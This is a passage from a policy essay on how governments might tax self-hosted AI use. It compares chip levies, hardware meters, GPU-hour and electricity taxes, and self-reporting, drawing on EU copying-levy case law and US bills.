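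A credit could fix this by letting the API company subtract the levy on its chips from the tax on its sales. If it kept the GPU busy 80% of the time, it would owe about $2,525 on its sales and pay $631 after the credit. At 40% utilisation, it would owe only $1,262 on its sales, which is less than the levy, so the government would have to decide whether to refund the difference. Many API companies rent their chips, so they would need a document from the compute provider showing how much levy the rent included, much as businesses use invoices to reclaim value-added tax.

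Buyers also use data-centre chips for other work, such as AI research, weather forecasting and chemistry. A levy on every chip would tax all of this unless the buyer could claim an exemption. To grant one, the tax office would need to know how the buyer used the chip, and it would have chosen a hardware levy to avoid having to find that out.

### Old and smuggled chips

A levy on new sales doesn't apply to chips already in use. Epoch AI counted about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at $1,893 each, the levy on them would have been about $30 billion. If the levy pushed up the rent on new servers, owners of old chips could charge more for theirs and keep the difference. The exemption would shrink as old chips wore out, but buyers would have a reason to stock up before the levy began.

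A $6 tax on a graphics card would give people little reason to smuggle it, but at the corrective rate, someone who brought ten data-centre GPUs into the country undeclared would save nearly $1.9 million. Smugglers already move such chips into China despite American export controls. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation that found buyers using shell companies and purchases made in the name of research. These smugglers are evading export controls rather than a tax, but a high enough tax would give others a reason to use the same methods.

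Rounds's bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that their information brings in. A tax office could offer the same reward, since the staff of a data centre are likely to know where its chips came from. The reward would be much less useful for catching someone who brought home one card in a suitcase.

### Europe's private copying levies

Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use, and EU law requires those countries to compensate the rightholders. Nobody can count the copies made at home, so governments often put a levy on the products used for copying. Austria's began as a levy on blank tapes. Courts and legislators later extended it to other storage, including computer hard disks and the memory in phones, as the Austrian law firm DORDA explains. A levy on AI hardware would need the same kind of revision. If it covered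 only graphics cards, it would miss computers like the Mac Studio, which can hold a larger model than most graphics cards can.

The company that first sells the product in Austria owes the levy. The Austrian statute, set out in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), exempts small businesses and anyone who acquires storage for no more than 10,000 hours of recordings in six months. This limits how many people and businesses have to remit the levy. A chip levy could have a similar threshold, so that a person who orders one graphics card from abroad doesn't have to file a tax return.

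Collecting societies, which gather the private copying levy for artists and publishers, publish tariffs for the products covered. The EU's copyright directive recommends basing compensation on the possible harm to rightholders, and says no payment may be due where that harm is minimal. The levy thus resembles a corrective tax, but is based on an estimate of typical copying rather than a count of actual copies. Small payments can raise a lot. At an illustrative €5 per phone, a country where people buy 10 million phones a year would collect €50 million, whether the owners copied thousands of songs or only streamed them.

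Business buyers objected to paying for private copying. In the leading case, SGAE, a Spanish agency that manages authors' rights, sued Padawan, a distributor of discs and devices, for unpaid levies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2010 that Spain could not apply the levy indiscriminately. The Court required a link between the levy and the product's presumed use for private copying, Out-Law News reported. Products that sellers did not offer to private users, and that were clearly meant for other purposes, had no such link. Letai (2010), in *Private Copying Levy in the Eye of the Storm*, took the ruling to mean that companies and public authorities should be exempt, but stressed that it did not abolish the levy.

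For private buyers, however, the Court required only that a device could make copies, as the law journal blog JIPLP (2010) explains. A collecting society did not have to show that a particular buyer had made copies. By the same reasoning, a gamer would owe the levy on a graphics card because the card can run a language model. This is convenient for a tax office, but it's a weak argument for a corrective tax, which should depend on what people do with the card.

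The ruling interprets copyright law, so it would not bind a legislature that wanted to tax AI. But a tax on AI hardware would probably cause the same dispute, this time with private buyers having the better claim to an exemption. In the copyright case, businesses had the better claim because private users do most private copying. With AI, companies that buy data-centre GPUs are quite likely to run models on them, while most of the people who paid the tax without running models would be private buyers of gaming cards. These buyers are also the hardest to exempt, because the shop cannot tell which of them will download a model.

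### Copies in the cloud

A second dispute concerned the kind of double payment that worries API companies. Strato, a German company, rents online storage to businesses and individuals. The Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana wanted it to pay the levy on storage that Austrians used. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Private Copying Levies for Cloud Storages?*, the commercial court in Vienna rejected the claim because Strato sold no physical storage in Austria. Strato also argued that it and its customers had already paid the levy. The price of its servers included a German levy, and its Austrian customers had paid one on the phones and computers they used to upload files.

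The case went to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in March 2022 that a copy in the cloud counts as a private copy, even though someone else owns the server. But a country doesn't have to charge the storage company if rightholders get fair compensation another way. In principle, the person who makes the copy should pay. If that person is too hard to identify, the country may collect from the manufacturer or importer of the servers and let them pass on the cost, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-433/20 Austro-Mechana* (2022).

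The Court also limited the total levy. Saving one song in the cloud can involve a phone, a server and then a laptop, and a country may put a levy on all three, but the levies together must not exceed the possible harm to rightholders from that copying. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the combined tax per token. If a million tokens do $2 of harm and the chip levy already comes to $2 per million tokens, an API company that uses the chip should owe nothing more. The credit achieves this as long as the forecast of the chip's output is right.

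A chip levy would have the same problem with borders as Strato, which had servers in Germany and some customers in Austria. The country where a company buys the chip would get the revenue, even if every token goes to users elsewhere. An American self-hoster who rents a server in Canada would pay a Canadian levy or none. The token tax that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose avoids this because the revenue goes to the customer's country.

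### Exemptions and refunds

An exemption lets a buyer avoid the levy at the time of sale, while a refund makes the buyer pay first and claim the money back. With an exemption, a film studio could buy GPUs for animation without paying the levy and start running a language model on them a year later. If the levy were instead refunded at the end of each year, the studio would have to show how it had used the GPUs before it got any money back. The refund is safer for the government, but a small firm has to find the money in advance.

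For consumer hardware, the amounts are too small for either to work well. If a tax official earning $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to check a claim, a $6 refund costs $10 to process. It would be cheaper to exempt consumer devices, or to set the levy low enough that few people mind it. The same $10 check is reasonable for a data-centre GPU, where the refund could be up to $1,893. A government could also avoid many claims by exempting chips that can't run large models at a useful speed, but manufacturers would then design products to fall just under the limit.

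A corrective tax makes these choices harder. Exempting a graphics card from a $6 levy costs the government little, but a $631 levy gives the buyer good reason to claim an exemption, even falsely. An official would have to decide whether a buyer who claims to only play games is telling the truth, and that buyer could still download a model later.

### Tariffs and export fees

Governments already collect money on chips and control where they go. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists a tax on computer equipment, which data-centre operators would pay, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers or exporters would pay. He also notes that exemptions from state sales taxes help fund the AI boom. A state could start taxing AI hardware by ending an exemption, though a sales tax depends on the chip's price, not on how many tokens it will process.

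So few companies are involved that officials can deal with each one. In November, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence when chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world transfer certain advanced chips for a designer it has not approved or authorised (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The department also counts the chips it lets China buy. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A levy of $1,893 on each of those chips would come to about $1.7 billion.

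The licences followed a decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. President Trump announced that 25% of the proceeds would go to the US government. In January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, but exempted those meant for American data centres. These charges show that a government can collect at a few points in the supply chain. But they would do little about self-hosting in the United States, because an export fee applies to chips that leave the country and the tariff did not cover the chips that American companies were most likely to use.

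Export revenue can also vanish. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of H200s to China. A levy on domestic sales would raise steadier revenue, but it would have to cover chips from American factories as well as imports. A levy on imports alone would favour local production, which is a separate goal from pricing the harm of AI.

### A meter in the chip

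Irwin and colleagues want researchers to solve the self-hosting problem by monitoring hardware. They start from an international registry of advanced GPUs, which Sastry and colleagues proposed in 2024 to help governments track who could train or run the most capable models. A registry shows only who has the chips, not whether a company's GPUs are idle or processing a billion tokens a day, so Irwin and colleagues ask whether the chips could also provide reliable evidence of how their owners use them.

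They suggest attestation, in which a chip proves facts about itself with a cryptographic signature. The proof can come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. They leave the design to future research, but a tax meter might work as follows.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and enters the chip's serial number and first buyer in the registry. Later owners record any resale.
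2. A counter in the protected part of the chip adds up the work it does.
3. Each month, the chip signs the reading with its key, and the owner sends it to the tax office. A cluster with no internet connection could hand in its readings on a memory stick.
4. The tax office checks the signature against the registry and bills the owner.

The tax office would also need a rule for missing readings. Irwin and colleagues propose a "norm tax" that would charge API companies for an average amount of use when an auditor can't trust their token counts. For metered chips, the tax office could be stricter and assume that a chip with a missing reading ran at full speed. In the running example, that would be 3.3 billion tokens a month, and the owner would owe $66 at the lower rate or about $6,600 at the corrective rate. An owner who used the chip 60% of the time would cut that tax by 40% by sending in the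 reading.

Unlike a levy, a meter would tax each additional token. A company that let its server run agents overnight would owe more than one that used its server only in the mornings. Metering would also cover chips that a company had moved or resold, provided they contained the meter and someone kept the registry up to date.

### What the meter would count

A meter on a chip can count arithmetic operations, but how many tokens those operations process depends on the software. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses all of its 30 billion parameters for every token therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion at a time, needs about 6 billion. If the meter recorded 6 × 10^18 operations in a month, the owner could have processed about 100 million tokens with the first model or a billion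 with the second. A weather simulation, which produces no tokens, might give the same reading.

The government could tax computing operations instead of tokens. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit, but they object that the tax would fall whenever models became more efficient. If a developer halved the operations needed to write the same website, the tax would halve too, although the model would still replace the same amount of human work. Their objection also applies to a tax on harm, since a fraudulent email does the same damage however efficiently a model wrote it. They would accept a combination of token and operation taxes. For self-hosted models, the owner could declare the model and the tax office could convert operations into tokens, but an owner could then save money by declaring a larger model than the one on the machine, because the same operations would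 convert into fewer tokens.

Electricity would be an even worse measure. Based on figures from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the owner of a B200 would pay nearly 12 times as much electricity tax per query when the chip handled one query at a time as when it handled 64. The tax would encourage owners to run more queries at once, which would save energy per query but not obviously improve safety.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

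Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, is the nearest thing to a working meter. It became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). The customer installs a small program on each server, which reports the GPUs' use, temperature, power and condition to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia designed it first for customers who run their own infrastructure, so it suits the private clusters that a tax on API sales misses. It also uses attestation to check the integrity of the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

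For a tax office, the service has two large gaps. It records how busy a GPU is, but Nvidia doesn't describe it as counting tokens. Customers also control the program. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part, and that the software could not switch off a chip. An owner who wanted to avoid tax would probably decline.

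On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, so that they can show American inspectors where their chips are. By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each had the computing power of several H100s, they would make up only a few per cent of the world's stock. The requirement shows that a manufacturer can make monitoring a condition of sale, and a government could ask it to do the same for domestic buyers. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is renting it, as TecnoAndroid's article points out, let alone what they are running.

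### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring some kind of chip monitoring, though to stop exported AI chips from ending up in China rather than to collect tax. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

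*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, though Rehman stresses that she has no legal training. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that it can check whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism need not be electronic, and periodic visits by an inspector could be enough. The department could require better mechanisms later, but in the worst case not until about four years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, a tax that relied on those improvements might have to wait until the end of 2030, and older chips would still lack them.

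One provision would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which comes close to the registry that Irwin and colleagues have in mind. Rehman complains that the record is optional and argues that it would help verify future treaties. A foreign government that wanted to tax self-hosting could also use it to find large clusters, if the United States shared it. But the record would leave out chips that stay in the United States, so it wouldn't help tax an American company's private cluster there.

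The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, about as much as the illustrative levy would raise from 6,300 data-centre GPUs. A tax meter would cost more, because somebody would have to redesign the chips, read the counters and handle billing disputes. Manufacturers might also resist. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible before Nvidia adopted a form of it for its foreign customers.

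### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Metering is much better suited to data-centre chips than to consumer devices. A data-centre GPU in the example processes as many tokens as 300 consumer cards. The buyers are mostly organisations that keep accounts and have engineers to maintain the servers. There are also few manufacturers to persuade, and they already sell monitoring tools because customers want to know when a chip is overheating or idle.

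On a phone or laptop, a small model can run on the graphics processor, a separate AI processor or, more slowly, the main processor that also runs the web browser. A meter would have to monitor all three and distinguish a language model from a game or a camera filter on each. The manufacturer's software could keep a count, but the owner of an ordinary computer can install a different operating system. A government could ban such changes, but the ban would affect millions of people who do not run AI.

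A home meter would also intrude on people's privacy and raise very little money. It would have to send the state regular records of how people use their own computers, which would especially bother those who run models at home for privacy. At the lower rate, the owner of the average card in the example would owe 13 cents a month, less than the cost of sending the bill. At the corrective rate, the owner would owe about $13 a month, which might be worth collecting but would also be a reason to tamper with the meter or keep an older card without one.

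A government could therefore meter data-centre chips and put a flat levy on consumer devices. This would tax most self-hosted tokens in proportion to use if a fairly small number of busy servers produce most of them, which seems possible. A hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight would pay the levy when buying the graphics card, but no additional tax for running the agent.

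## Collecting through compute providers and data centres

A government could tax self-hosters who rent their servers without waiting for meters in chips. Compute providers already record how long each customer rents each machine, because they charge for it, and a law could make them add a tax to the invoice. Owners of private clusters get no such invoice, but a large cluster uses enough electricity for a tax office to find it, and one of the bills before Congress would tax that electricity.

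### What compute providers know about their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should help governments oversee AI developers, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with providers. The first two columns of the table summarise its findings, and the third adds how a tax office could use them.

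| Information | Does the provider have it? | Use for a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment card and internet address | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Identifying who owes the tax |
| Type and number of machines, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Taxing machine time |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Guessing the kind of work |
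| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Guessing the amount of work |
| Code and data, including which model runs | No | Counting tokens and judging their purpose |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, because customers would find them very hard or impossible to alter. Providers don't normally look at code or data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or the cluster needs repair, and Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable. A provider may therefore know that a customer rented eight H100s for 300 hours, but not whether the customer ran a language model, how many tokens it produced, or whether it wrote office letters or fraudulent emails.

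Heim and colleagues were considering much larger customers. They estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Very few customers rent on that scale, so a provider can ask each one what it is doing and check the answer. The self-hoster in the running example rents eight GPUs and looks like many other customers. Questioning all of them would cost far more, but providers already have billing records for every customer.

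### Telling language models from other work

A tax on AI use should ideally exempt a film studio that rents GPUs for animation. Researchers have made quick progress in identifying what kind of work a GPU is doing from physical signs, without reading the customer's code. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine standard readings from each GPU once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across nine GPU models, their classifier told AI training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

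A deployment tax needs a different distinction, because it has to separate inference from both training and non-AI work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) comes closer to this. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. A compute provider could fit such a probe to its own machines, whereas an outside inspector would need access to the building.

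A classifier that is 97% accurate could still send many tax bills to the wrong customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom run language models, and the classifier is wrong about 3% of each group. It would correctly bill 97 customers and wrongly bill 27, so more than a fifth of the bills would be wrong. Heim and colleagues worried about a 5% error rate for a similar reason, because a provider would be reporting innocent customers to a regulator.

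Customers could also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% for the most effective disguise they tried. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Both studies tested disguised training, but a tax evader would want to disguise inference. If disguising inference slowed the machine by a similar amount, nobody would do it to avoid a tax that added 4% to the rent, but many people might if the tax were several times the rent.

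A provider could also have customers declare their work and then check that the machine does nothing else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew during permitted work and looked for departures from that pattern. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in the permitted work, typically within three seconds. A provider could use it to check a studio that claimed an exemption for animation.

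The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate a provider with 1,000 exempt GPUs would get about 114 false alarms an hour. A dishonest customer could also spoil the original recording. The animation studio, for example, could run a language model while the provider was recording its normal work. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the check miss a hidden run entirely. Kimpson used one GPU and a very small model, so the results may not carry over to a whole data centre.

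### A tax on GPU-hours

A tax on machine time avoids most of these problems because it applies whatever the customer runs. The server in the running example produces 36 million tokens an hour at full load. A 2% tax on an API price of $1 per million tokens would come to 72 cents on that output, or 9 cents per GPU-hour. The table gives equivalent rates for the three things a government could tax through providers and data centres, assuming the server draws 10 kW.

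| Tax base | Rate equal to 2% of the API price | Rate equal to $2 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 9 cents per GPU-hour | $9 per GPU-hour |
| Tokens | 2 cents per million | $2 per million |
| Electricity | 7.2 cents per kWh | $7.20 per kWh |

Ramzanali's list of options includes a cloud computing tax, and a tax on GPU-hours would be a narrow version of it. Unlike a levy on the chip, a GPU-hour tax stops when the rental stops. A company that rents by the hour and keeps a server overnight to run its agents pays tax on those hours, so it has a reason to consider whether the agents are worth running. The effect is weaker for customers who reserve a server for months, because they owe the tax whether or not they use the server.

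Setting the rate requires an assumption about how busy the servers are. Under the 9-cent rate, a company using 20% of its server's capacity would pay 10 cents per million tokens, five times the intended amount. The corrective rate of $9 per GPU-hour would raise the server's rent from $20 to $92 an hour. Even with a 200% tax on the API, the company would have to keep the server 85% busy for self-hosting to be cheaper. If the rate were based on 60% utilisation instead of full utilisation, the tax would fall to $5.40 and the break-even would be about 59%, the same as under the chip levy.

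The tax also favours fast models. Patil's fastest test of Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 33 million output tokens an hour on one H100, so a tax of 9 cents an hour would come to less than 0.3 cents per million tokens. A company could cut its tax per token by choosing a smaller model, even if the tokens did just as much harm.

Newer chips do more work per hour, so the rate would have to depend on the type of chip. Heim and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate that work by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the hours of rental and an assumed utilisation. A tax office could use these estimates to publish an hourly rate for each type of chip. API companies that rent their servers would need a credit for the tax included in their rent, as they would with a chip levy.

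Non-AI customers would also pay the tax unless they could prove that their work was not AI. The lower rate would add 3.6% to a rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, and a government might reasonably decide that exemptions were not worth the trouble. The corrective rate would add $9 to the same rent, which an animation studio could not ignore, so the tax would still depend on the classifiers to determine who was exempt.

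### The three-stage audit

Taxing tokens would tie the tax more closely to use, but it requires someone to count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues want compute providers to check AI companies' token counts in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one fails.

1. Outside checks. The provider compares the tokens that the company reports with its own records of usage, without looking inside the model.
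2. Standard rates. The company pays the norm tax described earlier, based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses each time it runs.
3. Full access. The company shows an auditor how its model generated the output, so that the auditor can confirm the count.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the problems with the outside checks or the standard rates, so a tax introduced now would need auditors with full access. An AI company can often split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way and report the lowest count. It can also run a different model from the one it declares, or leave out the reasoning tokens produced before the visible answer.

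The audit works even less well when a customer runs its own model on a rented server. A self-hoster bills nobody, so there is no reported count to check. The provider would struggle to infer the count from the data leaving the server, because a million tokens of English text take up only about 4 MB, roughly the size of one high-quality photograph. Agents running on the same server can also exchange messages without sending anything outside it.

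Standard rates have a similar problem, because the provider knows what hardware the customer is using and for how many hours, but not which model the customer is running or how often. The tax office could assume that an eight-GPU server produces 21.6 million tokens an hour, which is 60% of its capacity, and charge 43 cents an hour, but that would in effect be a tax on GPU-hours.

An auditor with full access could inspect the model and any usage logs that the software keeps. But the customer controls those logs, and a hospital that self-hosts for privacy would risk exposing its patients' records to the auditor. At a tax of 2 cents per million tokens, a server that is 20% busy would owe about $1,260 a year, and an inspection that took 20 hours at $40 an hour would use up $800 of that. At $2 per million, the same server would owe about $126,000, far more than the inspection would cost.

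It might work to tax GPU-hours by default and let customers request an inspection if they think they are paying too much. The burden of proving low use would then fall on the customers who benefit from it. Irwin and colleagues write that self-hosted models lack the natural intermediary that makes API companies auditable. This is true of private clusters but too pessimistic about rented hardware, where the provider can at least charge the tax by time.

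Some customers hide their work even from the provider, using the trusted execution environments in the H100 and in many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. This would stop a provider from counting tokens by looking inside the server, but it wouldn't affect a tax on hours. Heim and colleagues think the same technology could eventually help with verification by letting a customer prove one fact about a program while keeping the rest secret. That fact might be a token count, although the technique was still unproven in everyday use when they wrote.

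### Taxing data centres' electricity

Private clusters have no compute provider, but they use power. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to tax data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. By late August it had gone to three committees, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026). Leddy reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kWh of taxed electricity. The money would go in equal parts to land conservation, housing, hazardous waste sites, highways and energy technology.

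A tax of one cent per kWh is a light tax on tokens. At full load, the example server uses 10 kWh in an hour and produces 36 million tokens, so the tax comes to about 0.3 cents per million tokens, a seventh of a 2% tax on the API price. It would add 10 cents to the server's $20 hourly rent and would hardly affect anyone's choice between an API and self-hosting.

The bill applies to any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and has a rated capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt, regardless of who owns it or whether it runs AI. The tax would therefore cover a bank's private cluster or a data centre full of email servers if either was large enough. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Salinas's office says the tax covers electricity generated on site as well as power from the grid, so a company could not avoid it by building its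 own power plant.

One megawatt is a high threshold for self-hosting. It can power 100 of the example servers, or somewhat fewer once cooling is included. At full load, 100 servers would produce about 86 billion tokens a day, around 1% of the traffic on OpenAI's API in late 2025. They would cost $50 million at the price in Red Hat's example. A company could own all of these servers and owe no tax. A hospital with ten servers would be at about a tenth of the threshold.

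The bill's wording leaves other ways to avoid the tax. It has no rule for combining the capacity of one owner's buildings, so two clusters of 0.9 megawatts each on separate sites would apparently go untaxed. A large server room inside an office tower may not count at all, because the tower does not mainly contain computers. By contrast, a small cluster in a rented corner of a big data centre would bear the tax, since the threshold depends on the facility's capacity and not on each customer's share of it.

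With a tax of a penny per kWh, few owners would redesign a cluster around these rules. A 1.1-megawatt cluster running at full power all year would owe about $96,000, which is small beside the cost of its servers. To match a corrective tax of $2 per million tokens, the electricity tax would have to be $7.20 per kWh, or 48 times the 15 cents that the home user in the earlier example pays for power. No ordinary data centre could bear that, so a corrective tax on electricity would have to separate the power used for AI from the power used for everything else. Faivre and Cen point out that this is much harder than reading the meter. For example, they ask whether electricity used to answer web searches counts as AI use if the search data later helps train a model.

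Electricity use per query depends on how many queries a chip handles at once, as described earlier. The owner can also change the energy needed for each calculation by adjusting the chip's voltage or the format of the numbers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips and concluded that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation an owner could hide. A tax office can tax electricity without knowing the amount of computation, but it would need to estimate that amount to check declared token counts against electricity bills.

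Collecting the tax would be comparatively simple. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require data-centre operators to report how much electricity and water they use. Those reports could help a tax office find large private clusters.

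### Senator Wyden's tax on receipts

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would instead charge companies that operate data centres in the United States a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, released it on 6 August and planned to follow it with draft legislation in the autumn. At an illustrative 3%, the provider of the $20-an-hour server would owe 60 cents for each hour of rental, or 7.5 cents per GPU-hour. For rented hardware, Wyden's tax would work much like the GPU-hour tax, with the advantage that it would automatically be higher for better chips because they rent for more.

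A private cluster has no receipts because its owner doesn't sell anything. The staff saw that the largest technology companies could avoid the tax the same way, by running AI services in their own data centres. For those companies, the tax office would calculate minimum receipts from part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin.

This method would suit private clusters well. Red Hat's $500,000 server costs about $14 an hour over four years. With $3 an hour for power and labour and a 15% margin, its deemed receipts would be $19.55 an hour, almost the same as the rent on the example server, and a 3% tax would be 59 cents an hour. But the staff would apply the method only to data centres run or mainly used by very large companies. They suggest thresholds of $25 billion in data-centre assets or $2 billion a year in spending on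 data-centre services, so a bank with a $50 million cluster would be far below both.

Small company IT departments would be exempt if they served only the company's own workforce and the company sold no AI or cloud services. Even if the bank's cluster were too large for that exemption, the bank might still owe no tax on it, because the cluster would have neither actual nor deemed receipts. Together, the proposals would affect the five routes as follows.

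| Route | GPU-hour tax on rentals | H.R. 10102 | Wyden's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | If the developer rents its chips | Yes, in data centres above 1 MW | Yes |
| Third-party API for open-weight models | If the host rents its chips | Yes, in data centres above 1 MW | Yes, except in small local data centres |
| Rented general-purpose hardware | Yes | Yes, in data centres above 1 MW | Yes, except from small local operators |
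| Private cluster | No | Only in facilities above 1 MW | Only if the owner is among the largest companies |
| Consumer device | No | No | No |

Wyden's proposal would also favour old equipment. For all but the largest companies, it would cut a data centre's tax by the share of its assets that dates from before 2024. A data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less. This makes sense for a tax aimed at the recent construction boom, but an agent running on an old GPU can do as much harm as one running on a new GPU.

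### Small providers and foreign clouds

Wyden's staff would exempt small local operators as long as they don't sell to the largest cloud companies. This exemption would matter little in a scheme to detect the training of leading models, because no small provider has 60,000 H100s. But a self-hoster needs only eight GPUs, or even one, which a small provider can supply. Under H.R. 10102, a rental company with 100 example servers in its own building could take in $17.5 million a year without paying the tax. If a corrective tax had the same exemption, self-hosters would have reason to move to companies of that size.

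A GPU-hour tax would not need such a high threshold, since even a small rental company must track hours to bill its customers. Customers could still split their work among several providers, a problem that Heim and colleagues discuss for training. Splitting would reduce the tax only if each provider or customer had a tax-free allowance instead of being taxed from the first hour.

Foreign clouds are harder to tax. Text takes up so little space that an American company can use a server in Canada almost as easily as one in Ohio. Few companies would switch to save 9 cents per GPU-hour, but a $9 tax would make a foreign rental cheaper even at three times the American price. Heim and colleagues expected the same problem with any oversight of compute providers and thought it would succeed only if many countries adopted it. Wyden's staff did not settle how to treat foreign data centres, but they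 did propose a rule for data centres in space. If an operator tried to pass off its satellite as a foreign asset, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. The same rule could apply to payments for servers in other countries.

Existing ideas for identifying cloud customers would not help much. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American compute providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who train very powerful models. According to Heim and colleagues, the proposal implemented Executive Order 14110, which Rahman and Tajdari note ended in January 2025. The proposal covered foreign customers of American companies, but a tax on American use needs to cover Americans, including those who rent compute abroad.

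A domestic provider could collect a GPU-hour tax without knowing who its customers were, as a petrol station does with fuel duty. It would need to check identities only for exemptions and refunds. If the provider were abroad and did not cooperate, the tax office would have to rely on the customer to declare the rental. A large, audited company might well do so, but a hobbyist paying by card probably would not.

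## Self-reporting by private clusters and home users

Owners of private clusters and home computers would have to declare their own use, as customers of foreign clouds would. Tax law already includes several similar duties, though most households seem to ignore the best documented one.

### Duties to declare in existing law

American states with a sales tax also have a use tax, which residents owe on things they buy without paying the state's sales tax, such as goods from a state that has none. The two taxes have the same rate, and any sales tax already paid is subtracted from the use tax owed, so nobody should gain by shopping elsewhere. By 2012, 27 states had a line for use tax on their income tax returns. The results given here for that year are from Manzi (2015), *Use Tax Collection on Income Tax Returns in Other States*.

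| State | Share of returns reporting use tax | Average tax on those returns |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | 10.2% | $60 |
| New York | 4.3% | $82 |
| Connecticut | 0.9% | $876 |
| California | 0.7% | $154 |
| Mississippi | 0.2% | $95 |

Some people who reported nothing did not owe the tax. But 13 states printed tables to help taxpayers estimate it, based on the assumption that a person with an income of $50,000 made about $300 to $900 in untaxed purchases a year. If half of all filers owed the tax, about a fifth of those who owed it in Maine paid it, compared with about one in seventy in California.

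Reminders increase self-reporting a little. In Illinois, about 6,000 returns brought in $5.54 million in use tax in 2009. The next year the state added a line for the tax to its income tax form, and more than 200,000 returns brought in $11.9 million. *Paying the State Use Tax*, a study of Nebraska, found that a postcard to taxpayers more than doubled the likelihood of reporting, but the rate remained extremely low. The states got a much better remedy in 2018, when the Supreme Court let them require out-of-state sellers to collect the tax. That remedy isn't available for self-hosting because there is no seller.

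All these rates are for households. A firm should comply more often because it keeps purchase records that an auditor can check, though the household figures don't measure the difference. In Connecticut, a significant share of use tax came from people with incomes above $1 million, and Manzi suggests that past audits there may have had a lasting effect on compliance. Minnesota exempts individuals whose untaxed purchases total less than $770 a year, because collecting such small sums could cost more than they bring in, but the exemption doesn't cover items for business use.

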